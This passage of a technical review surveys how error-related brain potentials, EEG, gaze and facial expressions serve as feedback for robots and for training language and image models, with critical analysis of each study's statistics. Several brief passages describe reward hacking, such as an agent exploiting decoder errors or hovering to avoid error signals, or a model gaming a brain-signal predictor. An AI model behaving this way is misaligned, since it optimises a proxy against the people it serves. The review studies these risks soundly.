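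In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues applied the method to a robot called Baxter that chose between two objects. An observer sitting half a metre away saw a light come on beside the correct object. Baxter indicated its choice by moving its arm sideways, which released a switch that marked the start of the movement. The system recorded 800 milliseconds of EEG and classified it in another 10 to 30 milliseconds. If it detected an ErrP, Baxter showed an embarrassed face on its screen and reached for the other object. The observers were untrained, and the decoder needed only 50 training trials.

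The demonstration shows that an ErrP can redirect a robot mid-movement, but not that it makes the robot more accurate. The researchers had programmed Baxter to choose correctly 70% of the time. When they reanalysed the recordings with a decoder trained on all the data, Baxter would have ended up with the correct object in only 64% of trials, and the live decoder performed worse. Baxter would therefore have been more accurate without the observers' corrections. One reason may be that the researchers set the live decoder's threshold to give missed errors more than twice the weight of false alarms, because a missed error could injure someone. The results also come from only four people, since the researchers excluded a fifth who had been meditating.

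A second ErrP was more promising. Observers often produced one when Baxter wrongly switched objects or wrongly kept to its first choice. After a wrong switch, this response was about twice as large as the first and varied less from person to person, perhaps because the observers knew Baxter was supposed to follow their feedback. In the offline analysis, using the second response raised accuracy to 74%. That is only slightly better than the 70% Baxter achieved without correction, so the second correction would mostly have recovered the accuracy lost to the first.

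Baxter could probably do better by taking into account whether it had just switched its choice. If it had, the only possible mistake is a wrong switch, which the decoder identified with 87% accuracy, against 58% by chance. If it hadn't, the only possible mistake is a wrong first choice that the decoder initially missed. Accuracy in this case was 83%, but chance was already 73%. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues did not use the second response to control the robot live.

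### Inferring where a cursor should go

A machine can also combine several reactions to estimate what the person wants and act on that estimate, rather than use each reaction once to undo an action. Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) did this in *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*. Their volunteers watched a cursor jump between neighbouring points on a grid with a target in one corner. At first the cursor moved at random, with up to eight directions available. It became more likely to repeat a direction when the decoder classified the move as good, and less likely to when the decoder classified the move as bad. The volunteers didn't know they were influencing the cursor.

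The table gives the typical (median) number of moves to reach the target. In the last column, a simulated cursor received perfect feedback.

| Grid | Random movement | Brain signal | Perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 | 90 | 23 | 14 |

The brain response carried over to the larger grid, even though the decoder had never received data from that layout. These medians don't show how long the slowest runs took. Sixteen people each watched 120 moves per grid, and the cursor reached the target 88 times on the small grid and 47 times on the large one. This is an average of about 22 and 41 moves per hit, including moves from runs that never reached the target.

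Zander and colleagues had the volunteers press one key for an acceptable move and another for an unacceptable one. The presses didn't affect the cursor, but they required people to judge every move deliberately, so the signal may have been clearer than it would be in someone watching idly. If the presses had been used to steer the cursor, the results would probably have been close to those with perfect feedback.

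The updating rule came from reinforcement learning, which makes this a borderline case, but the result was an estimate of the direction the person preferred. When the possible goals are known, Bayes' rule makes fuller use of each reaction:

P(target | reading) ∝ P(reading | target) × P(target)

After a reading, the probability of each target is proportional to its previous probability multiplied by the probability of getting that reading if the target were the correct one. Suppose the target is in one of four corners and the decoder is right 80% of the time. The cursor moves right, and the decoder detects an error. If the target is on the left, the move was wrong and this reading had a probability of 0.8. If the target is on the right, the move was correct and the reading had a probability of 0.2. Multiplying each corner's starting probability of 25% by the matching figure, then rescaling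 so the total is 100%, gives 40% for each corner on the left and 10% for each on the right. The table continues the example for a person who wants the top left corner.

| Move | Reading | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Right | Error | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Up | No error | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% |
| Left | No error | 75% | 5% | 19% | 1% |
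| Up | Error (wrong) | 47% | 3% | 47% | 3% |

The mistaken reading in the last row only cancels the earlier correct reading about moving up. Two more correct readings about vertical moves would raise the probability that the goal is the top left corner to 89%.

Once the machine has a good estimate of the goal, it can plan the remaining moves itself. Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez argue for this in *Shared-control brain-computer interface for a two dimensional reaching task*, because EEG conveys so little information per second that a person directing every step would take a long time to finish a complex task. *Shared Control of a Robot Using EEG-Based Feedback Signals* describes a related algorithm that infers the user's goal from ErrPs by policy matching, which looks for the goal whose best moves fit the person's reactions. Zander and colleagues suggest that the machine could also choose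 moves in order to learn from the person's reactions, but warn that a system that does this could work against its user.

### Learning how close to pass a wine glass

People sometimes agree with a robot's destination but not its route. Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021), in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, studied a robot arm that had to move around a wine glass. The robot planned its own path, and the person's reactions were meant to determine how wide a detour it took. The intended users are people with severe motor disabilities, who would find it hard to demonstrate the movement they want.

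The method was inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a reward that would explain examples of behaviour. Here the robot produced the example paths itself, and each path had a weight of 1 − p, where p is again the ErrP decoder's estimated probability of an error. Unlike Kim's reward of 1 − p, this weighting does not reward the robot for prolonging its task, because each path receives a single weight, however long it takes.

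The algorithm used three to five weighted paths to estimate a reward that depended on distance from the glass. The reward was highest in a ring around the glass, and the ring moved toward the paths with large weights. The robot then adjusted its planner to follow the ring, and each new path became another example.

A mistaken weight shifts the ring only a little. In one case, the decoder gave weights of 0.91 and 0.81 to two paths and 0.35 to a third that was nearly the same, and the algorithm produced a path between them. In another, the decoder gave a weight of 0.84 to a path the person had rejected, but the new path stayed close to the two the person had accepted.

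In the first experiment, eight people held a joystick to one side while the robot moved. If the arm seemed likely to hit the glass, they released the joystick, which made the arm swerve away. They corrected 60 of 224 paths (27%) before the robot adapted and only 9 of 336 (3%) afterwards. In a second experiment, five people had the robot move objects around a cluttered table, and corrections fell from 41 of 192 paths (21%) to 24 of 320 (7.5%). The robot also learned different paths for different people, passing close to the glass for one volunteer and keeping well away from it for another.

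The participants reacted to the same arm and glass that the robot was learning about, so the results are better evidence of a learned preference than Kim's replayed recordings. It is less certain that the brain signal was responsible. The paths before adaptation were random, and each person saw about four collisions, so a fixed wide detour would also have reduced corrections. The examples included the swerves that people caused by releasing the joystick, so the algorithm might have found an acceptable path even if it had weighted every example equally. Rerunning the algorithm with equal or shuffled weights would show how much the ErrPs contributed.

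The joystick also gave the robot an explicit signal that something was wrong. The researchers used the moment of release to train the decoder. In later use, it was right 83% of the time when they specified which moments to classify and 70% when it had to search the continuous recording. Only about one trial in six contained an error, so if these figures are plain accuracies, a decoder that never detected an error would have scored about 83%. In a control experiment, people watched while someone else held the joystick, and their responses to errors were not significantly different. This suggests that the ErrP isn't a by-product of moving the hand, but a robot could still learn from the hand movement alone if the user can make it. Iwane et al. (2024) apply ErrPs to moments when a virtual reality avatar no longer moves as its user expects, a setting with less outward behavior to observe.

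### Telling a wrong goal from a wrong method

An ErrP indicates that something went wrong, but not what. New Atlas' *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* gives the example of a person who asks a household robot for a drink and wants water. The robot might pursue the wrong goal by bringing coffee, or pursue the right goal in an unexpected way by walking to the kitchen tap when there is a bottle of water beside the person. If the robot treated every error signal as evidence against its goal, the person's surprise about the tap could lead it to make coffee instead.

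Neural Value Alignment, published in August 2026 by researchers at the Korean university KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia, tries to separate these cases using two kinds of prediction error. The reward prediction error, the δ of the dopamine theory, would be negative for the coffee. The state prediction error measures how unexpected an event was, regardless of whether it was good or bad. Models of learning often define it as 1 minus the probability that the observer gave to the event. If the person thought there was a 10% chance that the robot would go to the kitchen instead of reaching for the bottle, the trip produces a state prediction error of 0.9. If tap water is just as welcome, the reward prediction error is zero.

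Researchers recorded EEG from people watching an AI system perform tasks. The EEG showed one pattern when the system had the wrong goal, another when it used an unexpected method, and a third when both happened. A neural network learned to tell these patterns apart. In the proposed algorithm, a state prediction error makes the machine keep its goal and change its method, and a reward prediction error makes it search for the goal again.

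The evidence that this helps a machine adapt comes from simulations. When the simulated person's goal suddenly changed, an agent that received both kinds of error adapted faster than agents that received only one kind or only observed the person's behaviour. It also coped better than existing methods when some feedback was missing. KAIST's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the decoder's accuracy, though the practical value depends heavily on how often the decoder confuses the two errors. Mistaking a method error for a goal error could be worse than missing it, because the machine would abandon a correct goal.

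The two may be hard to tell apart outside the laboratory. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the feedback-related negativity reflects bad outcomes or mere surprise, which is close to the distinction the decoder has to make. The observer may also misread what the machine is doing. Someone who sees the robot walk to the kitchen may assume that it is going to make coffee, and react as if the goal were wrong when only the method is unusual. And because a state prediction error has no sign, a method that is better than the person expected can also cause one. A robot that changed its method after every such signal would end up doing what people expect, even when it had found a method they would have preferred.

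### How much noise a correction can tolerate

Inferring a goal usually takes less data than learning from reward because there is less to learn. Suppose a machine must identify which of two equally likely goals a person has, and each of its moves is right for one and wrong for the other. To reach at least 95% confidence, it needs about 5 reactions on average if the decoder is right 80% of the time, 9 at 70% and 37 at 60%. The amount of data needed therefore grows about as steeply with decoder error as it does when learning from reward. But the robot arm that learned by Q-learning had to estimate up to 52 values, each from noisy rewards, while a machine that can already reach all 13 positions only has to infer which one the person wants.

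Correction also gives the machine less reason to exploit the decoder's mistakes. An agent rewarded for the absence of ErrPs can gain by hovering, or by doing anything else the decoder misreads as good. A machine that uses the signal as evidence about a goal gains nothing from a favourable reading, which only changes its estimate. Inverse reinforcement learning is less safe in this respect, because the robot then maximises the reward it inferred. Batzianoulis and colleagues limited the danger by making that reward depend only on the distance from the obstacle.

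None of this helps when a machine has to act on a single reaction. Baxter had only one chance to switch, so its decoder's mistakes could not average out. Some actions also can't be undone, such as a robot dropping a glass.

One weakness of combining reactions is that Bayes' rule, as used above, treats each reading as independent. If the observer looks away while the cursor moves right four times, the decoder will probably detect no error each time. Each reading multiplies the odds that the target is on the right by four, so they reach 256 to 1 even though the observer saw nothing. If the observer changes their mind about the target, the machine would need four contrary readings to bring those odds back to even. It can limit both problems by assuming at every step some chance that the goal has changed or the person has stopped watching, but it will then need more reactions to become sure.

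The method also fails if the person's real goal isn't on the list. Someone who wants the cursor in the middle of the grid will approve of a move to the right when the cursor is left of the middle and object to it when the cursor is right of it. A model that contains only the four corners will keep switching between them. An engineer can add "none of these" as a fifth possibility, under which errors and non-errors are equally likely after any move. If the person's reactions keep contradicting every corner, this possibility becomes the most probable, and the machine can stop and ask the person what they want.

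## Brain signals as preference data for language and image models

When a robot arm moves the wrong way, the control software can record when the movement began, so researchers know which stretch of EEG to decode. The timing is rarely that clear with a language model's answer, because people read it over seconds or minutes and may notice a mistake only after reading on. They then judge the answer as a whole, and an answer with one wrong date can still be better than a vague answer with no errors. Even a complete record of a reader's reactions to errors would therefore not show which of two answers the reader prefers.

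### Reactions to single words

Showing text one word at a time can create a clear moment of error. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, did this with 27 people. Each person looked at an image for six seconds and then read an AI model's sentence about it, with each word on screen for 750 milliseconds. Half of the 120 sentences contained a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false detail, such as the wrong number of objects. After each sentence, people pressed a key to say whether it matched the image, and they were right 84% of the time.

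Hallucinated words that people noticed caused stronger brain responses than ordinary words. These responses included the N400, a dip about 400 milliseconds after a word that tends to be larger when the word fits its context badly, and the P600, a later rise associated with reanalysing a sentence. Both are usually strongest further back on the head than a typical ErrP, so a decoder trained on responses to a robot's wrong moves may not detect them.

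The table shows how often a decoder told two kinds of word apart when given one of each. Chance is 50%.

| Comparison | Same person | New person |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed error and ordinary word | 94% | 86% |
| Missed error and ordinary word | 53% | 51% |
| Noticed error and missed error | 55% | 46% |

The result in the first row is impressive, especially for new people, but the other two rows are hard to reconcile with it. If missed errors looked just like ordinary words in the EEG, the decoder should have separated them from noticed errors about as well as it did ordinary words. It probably failed because it had too few examples, since people missed only about 12% of the hallucinations, or roughly seven each. The averaged recordings are better evidence that missed errors leave little trace in the EEG. They showed no significant difference between missed errors and ordinary words at any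 stage, though a small difference could have gone undetected.

At 750 milliseconds a word, people read 80 words a minute, perhaps a third of their normal speed, and a 300-word answer would take almost four minutes. At a normal pace, the eyes move on before the N400 response to a word peaks, so the responses to neighbouring words overlap. Because readers also skip words and go back, researchers need an eye tracker to match the EEG to the text.

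### Learning from film reviews

In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) trained a language model to write positive reviews, using existing recordings that combined EEG with eye tracking. The recordings came from twelve people who read about 400 sentences from film reviews and judged whether each was positive, neutral or negative.

They paired the sentences, treating a positive sentence as preferred to a neutral or negative one. Their decoder, adapted from the language model Llama-3-8B, scored each sentence from its text and the EEG features for each word. They trained it to score the preferred sentence higher than the other, using the formula that links rewards to choices in RLHF. The table shows how often two versions of the decoder picked the preferred sentence in pairs left out of training.

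| Input | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

The EEG added 3.6 points to one version and 2.5 to the other. The gap between EEG and random noise is larger, but it overstates the EEG's value because the noise made the decoder worse than text alone. A stricter control would use EEG from the same person reading a different sentence, which would have the statistical features of real brain data but no information about the sentence in question.

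Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method adjusts a language model directly from pairs of texts, without a separate reward model. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives a text, and π_ref is the probability given by a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns a number into a probability, and β controls how far the model has to move to fit the choices. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and σ gives 50%. If training doubles the probability of the chosen text and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, σ then gives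 53%. The EEG affects only which text counts as "chosen" and is never a quantity for the model to maximise. Nobody has to read the model's output during training.

The researchers compared human ratings, the text-only decoder and the decoder with EEG as sources of labels for the same 506 pairs. GPT-4o then judged which trained model wrote more positive reviews. The model trained on the EEG decoder's labels did about as well as the other two, or slightly better, and outperformed the original GPT-2-large. This is weak evidence that EEG helps, because the labels from text alone worked about as well. If the 3.6-point difference in accuracy held for these pairs, adding EEG would have corrected a net of only about 18 labels.

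The experiment also measured sentiment rather than preference. None of the twelve readers chose between reviews, and someone can enjoy a scathing review more than a gushing one. When the trained model was given a critic's complaint about a 77-minute film to continue, it responded enthusiastically and began praising the players of a game. This was a success by the experiment's standard, but a reader of the review probably wouldn't have wanted it.

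### Adding EEG to a capable reward model

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) came closer to real preference data. Twenty-one people compared pairs of answers from vision-language models, which respond to images as well as text, while researchers recorded their EEG. The recordings contained some information about which answer was better, and they matched people's labels more closely than labels from an AI model. Real EEG consistently outperformed noise, but adding it to existing reward models did not improve their performance.

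The two findings are compatible, because a signal can be informative without improving a more accurate predictor. Suppose a reward model gives answer A an 80% chance of being preferred, or odds of four to one. An EEG decoder that is right 60% of the time favours answer B, at odds of three to two. If their errors are independent, the combined odds are 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7 to one, still in favour of A. The EEG can change the choice only when the reward model is less than 60% confident. It helps even less if both make the same mistakes.

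This may also explain why EEG helped Harada and Oseki's decoder. The decoder learned its task from a few hundred sentences, so it had more room to improve with extra information than a reward model trained on many judgements.

Other implicit signals seem to help predict preferences when the text alone is a weak guide. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) had online workers question language models about topics of their choice and compare the answers, while a website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. The answers came from capable models and seldom contained obvious errors, and reward models that used only the text predicted the workers' preferences correctly about 55% of the time. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Training eight language models on the preferences predicted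 with mouse and gaze data raised rated quality by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for preferences predicted from text alone.

The 64% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. The mouse data also mattered more than the gaze data, so an EEG headset would have to improve on a signal that any website can collect from a mouse.

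### Steering an image generator

People can take in an image much faster than a page of text, which makes it easier to match a recording to a judgement. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) recorded EEG from ten people as they looked at AI-generated images next to the prompts used to generate them. Each person rated 130 images as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The best decoder, pretrained on a large collection of other EEG recordings, was right 80.7% of the time on a balanced set, compared with 70.2% for EEGNet trained from scratch.

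Zhang and colleagues asked for every rating twice and discarded images whose two ratings differed. This gave them cleaner training data, but the decoder probably does worse in ordinary use, where people are often unsure.

An image model then produced an image, and the decoder used the viewer's EEG to estimate the probability that the viewer was satisfied. If the probability was at least 50%, the system kept the image. Otherwise, a second AI model examined the image, rewrote the prompt to fix any defects, and sent the new prompt to the image model. This process could repeat up to five times. No model's parameters changed, so the system learned nothing for the next prompt. This use of the signal is closer to undoing a robot's action than to training on a reward.

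Five people judged the results. The table shows the share of images that satisfied them and a calculation of what the loop could achieve by selection alone.

| Image model | First image | After the loop | Selection alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 10% |
| Wanx-v1 | 7% | 18% | 18% |
| Wan2.2-t2i-flash | 33% | 65% | 64% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% | 70% |
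| Doubao-seedream-3-0 | 55% | 92% | 83% |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58% | 95% | 84% |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% | 88% |

The last column assumes that the decoder is right 80% of the time and that rewriting the prompt doesn't help, so every new image has the same chance of success as the first. For GPT-4o Image, 65 of 100 images are satisfactory. The decoder accepts 52 of those and 7 of the 35 unsatisfactory ones, so 52 of the 59 accepted images, or 88%, are satisfactory. The calculation is generous because some prompts are so hard that new attempts will keep failing.

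Selection by an 80% accurate decoder could account for nearly all of the improvement in three of the models, but rewriting the prompts must also have helped the others. The second model might have produced equally good images without the brain signal, by rewriting every prompt five times. Zhang and colleagues compared the loop's results only with the first image. They argue that the steady improvement from round to round shows that the EEG gave useful guidance, but repeated rewriting alone could produce the same trend. Testing whether the EEG helped would require comparing the loop with a version that always rewrites and another that stops at random.

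A third comparison, in which the viewer presses a key to accept or reject each image, would show how much the decoder's errors worsen the results. Zhang and colleagues designed the interface for people who can't easily speak or type, such as those with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), so its intended users may not be able to press a key. However, all ten people in the EEG recordings were healthy, and the decoder used the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before they pressed a key. For someone who can't press one, the system would need another way to find the moment of judgement. It could use the time when the image appears, but people take different amounts of time to decide.

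### A brain-derived term in the training objective

These experiments used brain signals to label pairs or decide when to stop. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes adding them to the reward that a language model maximises during RLHF. The paper calls this reinforcement learning from human brain (RLHB). It is theoretical and reports no experiment. Training would search for the model π that maximises the average of

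r(x, y) + α × B(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

over prompts x and the answers y that the model writes. The first term, r, is the ordinary reward model's score, learned from people's stated preferences. B is a single number derived from brain activity related to value, and α sets its weight. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model π_ref. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the logarithm is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23. With α at zero, the whole expression reduces to standard RLHF.

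The balance between α and β matters a great deal. The model that maximises this objective has a known form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^((r + α × B) / β)

If two answers were equally likely at first and have the same r, but differ by 1 in B, then with α and β both at 0.1 the fully trained model is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely to give the answer with the higher B. Raising α to 0.5 increases that ratio to e⁵, or about 148, so a modest error in the brain signal can make the model almost never give a good answer.

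Donoso would take B from regions involved in assigning value, such as the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Unlike an ErrP, which marks errors, this signal should rise for answers the reader values. Donoso notes that adding EEG to an existing rating session would cost little, but reaching the deep regions would take functional MRI. MRI's slowness matters less here than with a robot, because B describes a whole answer. Scoring individual phrases would need a faster method and an eye tracker to show what the person was reading.

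Donoso also suggests less direct uses. Signs of confidence in the brain could set how much weight each rating gets, and signs of surprise could flag answers for closer review. Errors in these signals would do less damage, since people's ratings would still determine which answers the model learns to prefer.

### Rewards from a predicted brain signal

Training requires a value for the term B for every answer the model writes, but nobody will have read most of those answers. If a person spent a minute on each of 100,000 answers, the recordings would take about 1,667 hours, or 42 working weeks. Researchers also couldn't make all the recordings in advance, because the answers change as the model learns. Donoso therefore allows B to come from a predictor, a model trained on a limited set of recordings to estimate the brain response to a new answer. In a large training run, most of the brain-derived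 reward would be predicted rather than recorded from a person.

Zhuang and colleagues have already trained a driving agent this way, using a network that estimated a driver's P3 from images of the road. They acknowledge that their predictor is specific to its scenario. A predictor for a language model would have to work for answers on almost any subject.

The predictor would also have less information than the decoders in the reading experiments. Harada and Oseki's decoder gained its 3.6 points by using a reader's EEG for each sentence. No EEG has been recorded for a newly written answer, so the predictor can keep that advantage only if it learned something about texts from the recordings that it did not learn from the ratings.

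Researchers cannot easily tell from brain data alone whether a predictor is accurate. Suppose a decoder identifies readers' judgements correctly 80% of the time, and a predictor agrees with the decoder on 80% of new answers. If the predictor's disagreements with the decoder are unrelated to the decoder's errors, the predictor matches the readers' judgements 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But if the decoder's errors are random, a predictor that always matched the readers' judgements would also agree with the decoder 80% of the time. A predictor can be more accurate than the decoder because random errors tend to cancel out over many recordings. Researchers have to ask some readers for their judgements to find out which case is closer to the truth.

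Consistent errors don't cancel out. If long or startling answers tend to produce a stronger signal regardless of their quality, the predictor will learn to score them highly, and the language model will learn to write them. The language model may also find answers that the predictor scores highly but that wouldn't interest a real reader, just as it can exploit an ordinary reward model.

Donoso suggests starting with existing models that predict brain activity from images, sound and language, since they have learned from far more recordings than a new project could collect. But Donoso warns that their training data may not cover signals related to value, and leaves open how many recordings, from how many people, a useful predictor would need. Donoso also proposes adding simple EEG equipment to rating sessions that are already planned, which would make it easier to record more people and so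 keep the predictor from fitting the peculiarities of a few brains. Combining methods, such as EEG and functional MRI, could keep it from fitting the quirks of any one method.

Researchers who record EEG during rating sessions could also train one reward model on the ratings alone and another on the ratings and the EEG, then see which better predicts the choices of new people. They would need to repeat this test on the latest answers from the model being trained, because a reward model that works on early answers may fail on later ones.

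## How implicit feedback differs from explicit feedback

Explicit and implicit feedback differ only in whether the person intends to inform the machine. An annotator who rates an answer while wearing an EEG cap gives both kinds at once, but intends only the rating to inform the machine. People who favour implicit feedback usually also expect it to be effortless, fast and hard to fake, but these properties don't always occur together.

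| Signal | Meant to inform the machine? | Is the person aware of it? | Can they withhold or shape it? | Cost to the person | Delay | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | Yes | Yes | Yes | A decision and a movement each time | About 0.2–0.8 seconds | Good or bad |
| Rating or comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Interrupts whatever they are doing | Seconds or longer | How good, or which is better |
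| Click on a link | No, meant to open the page | Yes | Yes | Nothing extra | Seconds | Interest, but not approval |
| Gaze | Usually not | Partly | Partly | A camera watching them | A fraction of a second | What they attend to |
| Facial expression | Sometimes | Partly | Mostly | A camera watching them | Varies, and can come before the event | Rough approval, often ambiguous |
| ErrP | No | No | Only indirectly | Cap, calibration and attention | Under a second | That something seemed wrong or surprising |

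A click is implicit feedback even though people make it on purpose and could easily choose not to. An ErrP is at the other extreme, because people can't feel the voltage, though they may notice the error that precedes it. *The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing*, a project summary from DFG, Germany's main research funder, similarly says that people can't choose when to feel emotions or stop a computer from detecting them. This lack of control is a moral problem as well as a technical feature. People do have some indirect control over an ErrP, since it weakens when they pay less attention.

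Poole and Lee classify feedback by channel rather than by intent. They use "implicit" only for social cues such as facial expressions and tone of voice, and call biological signals "intrinsic". This division is convenient for engineers, because a camera and an EEG cap need different software. But it puts a spontaneous frown and an ErrP in different categories, although the person intends neither as feedback.

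### Learning from faces

Facial expressions are a useful comparison for ErrPs because they are also spontaneous but need only a camera to record. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on its score, so they had a reason to care how it did. The researchers told them only that their reactions were "being recorded for research purposes", so they wouldn't try to teach the taxi with their faces.

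The signal was weak but detectable. Six of the researchers watched the videos with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three kinds of object by reward, but only one did significantly better than guessing. A neural network trained on facial movements and head motion also beat guessing (p = 0.0024). Ten new people then watched a taxi that used their faces to update its estimate of the rewards as it drove. In seven of the ten sessions, the taxi ended up favouring a ranking that led to the best behaviour. Guessing would probably have succeeded about a third of the time, because two of the six possible rankings put passengers first.

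The network also transferred to a robot sorting cans for recycling. It used viewers' reactions to rank eight recordings of the robot, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.70 (p = 0.034) with the correct one, where guessing would average zero. This is encouraging because the network was trained only on reactions to the taxi.

The viewers in Cui and colleagues' study sat in a quiet room with nothing else to look at. The researchers acknowledge that people at home or at work attend to their own tasks, so a robot would first have to work out whether a frown was related to it. Even a smile that is related to the robot can mean satisfaction or frustration. Cui and colleagues expect implicit feedback to convey less information than explicit feedback in the same amount of time, and propose it as a complement. AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025) describes how Candon began a PhD wanting to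 study learning from implicit feedback alone and went on to study both kinds.

### Cases that test the definition

The brain response of the annotator in the EEG cap is fairly easy to classify as implicit. The annotator knows about the recording but doesn't produce the response on purpose. Having to judge every answer may change the response, though, and the volunteers who watched the surgical robot also had to make judgments. An annotator who tried to strengthen the signal by imagining outrage at every bad answer would be giving partly explicit feedback.

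A frown can change from implicit to explicit feedback without looking any different. Suppose a person frowns after 30% of a robot's bad moves and 5% of its good ones. Each frown is then six-to-one evidence of a bad move. The person discovers that frowning makes the robot hurry, and starts to frown after 30% of its good moves too. A frown now carries no information about the quality of a move, but the robot still treats it as six-to-one evidence. Cui and colleagues warn that such manipulation could be harmful in a shared setting, such as a hospital where a robot is supposed to move through busy walkways without causing disruption. A deliberate frown isn't inherently worse than a spontaneous one, because the robot could treat it like a button press if it could detect that it was deliberate.

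*Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) points out that some experiments on implicit feedback ask people to teach the agent through their reactions, which makes the feedback partly explicit. Results from such experiments may overstate what a machine could learn from people who aren't trying to help it.

Brain signals can also be fully explicit, as when the user of an active brain-computer interface imagines a hand movement to give a command. Zander and Krol (2017) describe the brain-computer interface as a channel for either kind of input. Arguments for implicit feedback therefore don't automatically apply to everything recorded with EEG. Unlike a deliberate brain command, an ErrP takes no effort and can't be withheld, according to both supporters and critics of ErrPs.

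The lack of a response is harder to classify as implicit or explicit. Some researchers use "implicit feedback" for what a machine can infer when a person with a button doesn't press it. But not pressing is a deliberate way to approve if the person has decided to press only for mistakes, and it means nothing if they have stopped watching. The same ambiguity arises when a decoder treats the absence of an ErrP as approval.

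### The same algorithm with ratings and with EEG

The best way to test whether a brain signal adds anything to asking people is to train the same algorithm on each kind of feedback. *Neuroadaptive haptics* (2025) describes such an experiment at the Technical University of Berlin. People wearing a virtual reality headset and a vibrating glove picked up and moved an object. The object changed colour when they grasped it, and the system could add a sound, a vibration, both or neither. The algorithm had to find which of these four settings felt most like the real world.

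Each person first made 140 grasps and rated each one with a slider. The researchers labelled the EEG after each grasp as a match with the person's expectations if the rating was above that person's median, and as a mismatch if it was below. They trained a decoder on these labels, and the decoder was right 70% of the time. The algorithm then searched for the best setting twice, once with new ratings as its reward and once with the decoder's output. Each search stopped when the algorithm had chosen the same setting five times in a row. The correct answer was the setting with the highest average rating in the first stage.

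Eight people completed both searches. The algorithm found the correct setting for three of them with ratings and for two with EEG. With four settings to choose from, guessing would find the correct one for two of the eight on average, and for three or more about a third of the time. Neither kind of feedback clearly worked, so the experiment can't show which is better.

The two searches took the same number of steps on average. The researchers had decided in advance to call them equivalent if the difference was within five steps, but they had too few participants to show that it was. By my calculation, the data are compatible with a difference of almost ten steps in either direction, which is large for searches that typically took 25 to 30.

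The ratings behind this poor result were flawed, and a decoder trained on flawed ratings reproduces their flaws and adds errors of its own. People's ratings of two of the settings rose during the first stage, so the "correct" answer was unstable. The settings were also hard to tell apart, and only vibration and sound differed significantly. The researchers suspect that the slider, which returned to the middle after every rating, made people's answers less extreme.

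Poole and Lee describe an earlier comparison of implicit and explicit feedback by Luo and colleagues, who adapted Christiano and colleagues' method for learning from choices between clips. The viewer watched two clips of a simulated robot and silently decided which was better. The computer then picked one at random, and an ErrP meant that the viewer had chosen the other. For most viewers, the agent trained on ErrPs did slightly worse than one trained on explicit choices.

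That is a surprisingly small loss for a decoder that was right only 67% of the time. One wrong label in three should multiply the data needed by about nine, by the rule of thumb for randomly flipped rewards. The tasks may have been easy enough that both agents had plenty of data. Luo and colleagues also reported that the brain signal was quicker to collect, but this needs replication. A viewer who has already decided could press a key instead of waiting for the computer to pick a clip.

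### Are brain signals faster or more accurate than key presses?

Xu and colleagues argue that ErrPs beat manual labelling on accuracy, speed and comfort. In their study, online workers watched an agent move through a maze and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a wrong one. The table shows the share of moves that workers labelled correctly at three speeds, excluding workers who labelled fewer than half the moves. The figures in brackets include all workers.

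| Time per move | Correct moves | Wrong moves | Comfort, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 74% (57%) | 53% (42%) | 5.4 |
| 1 second | 70% (50%) | 53% (39%) | 4.9 |
| 0.5 seconds | 56% (35%) | 22% (14%) | 3.9 |

With 1.5 seconds per move, the ErrP decoder recognised 70% of correct moves and 73% of wrong ones. It did better than the workers on wrong moves and slightly worse than the more active workers on correct ones. But the workers were anonymous people on the internet, many of whom hardly took part, while the decoder used brain signals recorded from 12 people in a laboratory. A move that a worker didn't label also counted as a failure, whereas the decoder classified every move. Asking the people in the laboratory to label moves by pressing keys would have been a much fairer test.

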